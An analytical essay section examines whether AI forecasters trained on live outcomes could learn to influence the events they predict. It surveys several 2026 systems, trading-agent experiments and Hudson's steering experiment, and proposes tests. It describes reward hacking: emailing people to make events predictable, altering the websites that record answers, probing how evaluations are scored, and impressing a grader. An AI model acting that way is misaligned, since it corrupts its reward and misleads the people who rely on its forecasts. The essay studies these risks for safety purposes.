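A model trained on live questions, unlike one trained on past events, could affect its reward by influencing the outcome. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives a model 500 questions each evening about events due to be decided the next day. The following evening, the system looks up the answers, calculates the Brier scores and updates the model. One sample question asks whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84°F and 85°F, much like the contracts in the Paris case. Three small models generally became more accurate over eight days.

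FutureWorld meets the second condition, because training reinforces whatever searches came before a good score. It hardly meets the first, since the models' only tool was Google search, and a search can't change a thermometer reading. But if a developer added a tool for sending emails and trained the model to use it, the same process would also reinforce any emails that made events more predictable, without any change to the reward. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, includes tool calls and delegation among forecasting agents' actions, and either could let a system affect more than its own information.

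The training method provides some accidental protection against outcome manipulation. FutureWorld's models make four attempts at each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Attempts at a live question all concern the same real event, so they can affect one another, unlike attempts at a mathematics problem. An attempt that makes the event more predictable also helps the other three, which reduces its advantage over the average.

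Subtracting the average therefore works like joint scoring. In the version that Ye and colleagues use, an attempt's training signal is Hudson's zero-sum score multiplied by a constant, which is three quarters for a group of four. It also has the same weakness. If one attempt secretly makes an event 95% likely while the others forecast 60%, it beats the average and training reinforces the interference. Once all four attempts interfere in the same way, none gains an advantage, but nothing discourages them from continuing.

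Two other recent systems avoid the problem more thoroughly, though their designers had other reasons. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a search team that gathers evidence and a prediction team that makes forecasts from it. Real outcomes update the weights of only the prediction team, which just reads saved evidence and so can't act on events. The search team, which uses outside tools, improves through written lessons instead. This protection would weaken if developers later trained both teams together to improve accuracy.

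*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) rewards a forecasting system for its searches, evidence and reasoning instead of for correct predictions. Another AI model grades these before anyone knows the answer, so the system can't increase its reward by changing the event. The researchers chose this method mainly because outcomes are slow to arrive and a poor guide to quality. When they checked 150 forecasting attempts by advanced AI agents, attempts with reasoning errors predicted the right outcome about as often as those without.

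The best system trained this way had an average Brier loss of 0.147 on 126 Polymarket questions, which was better than GPT-5.5's 0.205 but worse than the human benchmark of 0.134. A developer can therefore train a competitive forecaster without rewarding it for how events turn out. However, the system may learn to impress the grader instead, for instance by citing more sources than it needs. That would make its forecasts worse, but it wouldn't give the system a reason to interfere with the event.

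### Agents that trade for profit

Live trading agents can affect markets, but the best-documented ones weren't trained on their profits. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January to March 2026. All six lost between 16% and 31%. Their only tools let them trade, search the web and keep notes. The researchers used the results only to evaluate the models. But each model received a summary of its recent wins and losses, so it could have changed its strategy without any change to its weights.

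*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis et al., 2026) describes a larger experiment in which 3,505 accounts traded cryptocurrency with users' money for 21 days. Every account used the same model, with fixed weights, and on each turn it could only buy, sell or wait. Within one hour, 1,544 of the accounts bought the same token. Many copies of a model can therefore put pressure on a price together without being told to. Only 16.2% of the accounts finished with a profit, so the model was not an expert manipulator.

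A firm that regularly retrained an agent on its trading profits, and let it contact people or publish online, would meet both conditions. The agent's winnings would again depend on liquidity. But the firm could also reward the agent for accurate forecasts, which would give it an incentive to influence events even when the markets on them are too thin to be worth trading.

Customers can also reward results without retraining a model, by dropping agents that lose money and copying those that make it. Successful agents would then spread, whatever they did to succeed. Hudson mentions economic competition as another route to forecasters that influence events. It works more slowly than training but requires no access to a model's weights, and customers who see only the profits can't tell which agents earned them honestly.

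### Looking for it in experiments

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have observed an AI forecaster acting on an event to improve its score. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because few forecasters have had both the means and the incentive. The usual measurements, such as the accuracy and calibration that Han and colleagues tracked, also wouldn't distinguish a system that made its own forecasts come true from one that was better at forecasting.

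The closest observed case is Hudson's own experiment, in which small neural networks advised simulated decision makers choosing among eight options. Networks trained only for accuracy learned to steer the choice toward predictable results. Their predictions became more accurate for the chosen option but less accurate across all eight, and the decision makers' results stopped improving. Joint scoring prevented this steering and reduced it in networks that had already learned it.

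Hudson's training method directly calculated how each forecast would affect the choice and adjusted the network accordingly. Ordinary training wouldn't include that calculation, so a system would have to find a useful action by trial and error. The networks could also influence events only through their forecasts. The experiment therefore shows that the incentive exists, but not how readily a language model with an email account would respond to it.

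A forecaster might also find it easier to change the recorded answer than the event. FutureWorld gets its answers from public websites, and altering one of those pages would improve the score as effectively as heating a thermometer would. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about how an evaluation was scored, so it is plausible that a forecaster would take an interest in the scoring process.

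Researchers could test for all of this in a simulated world. They could give a forecaster a messaging tool that influences only half of the events, then reward one copy for accurate forecasts and another for good reasoning. If the first copy learned to send more messages about the events it could influence, and the second didn't, rewarding accuracy would be the likely cause. Researchers could also train a third copy only on past events, then give it the tool to see whether such training is as safe as it looks.
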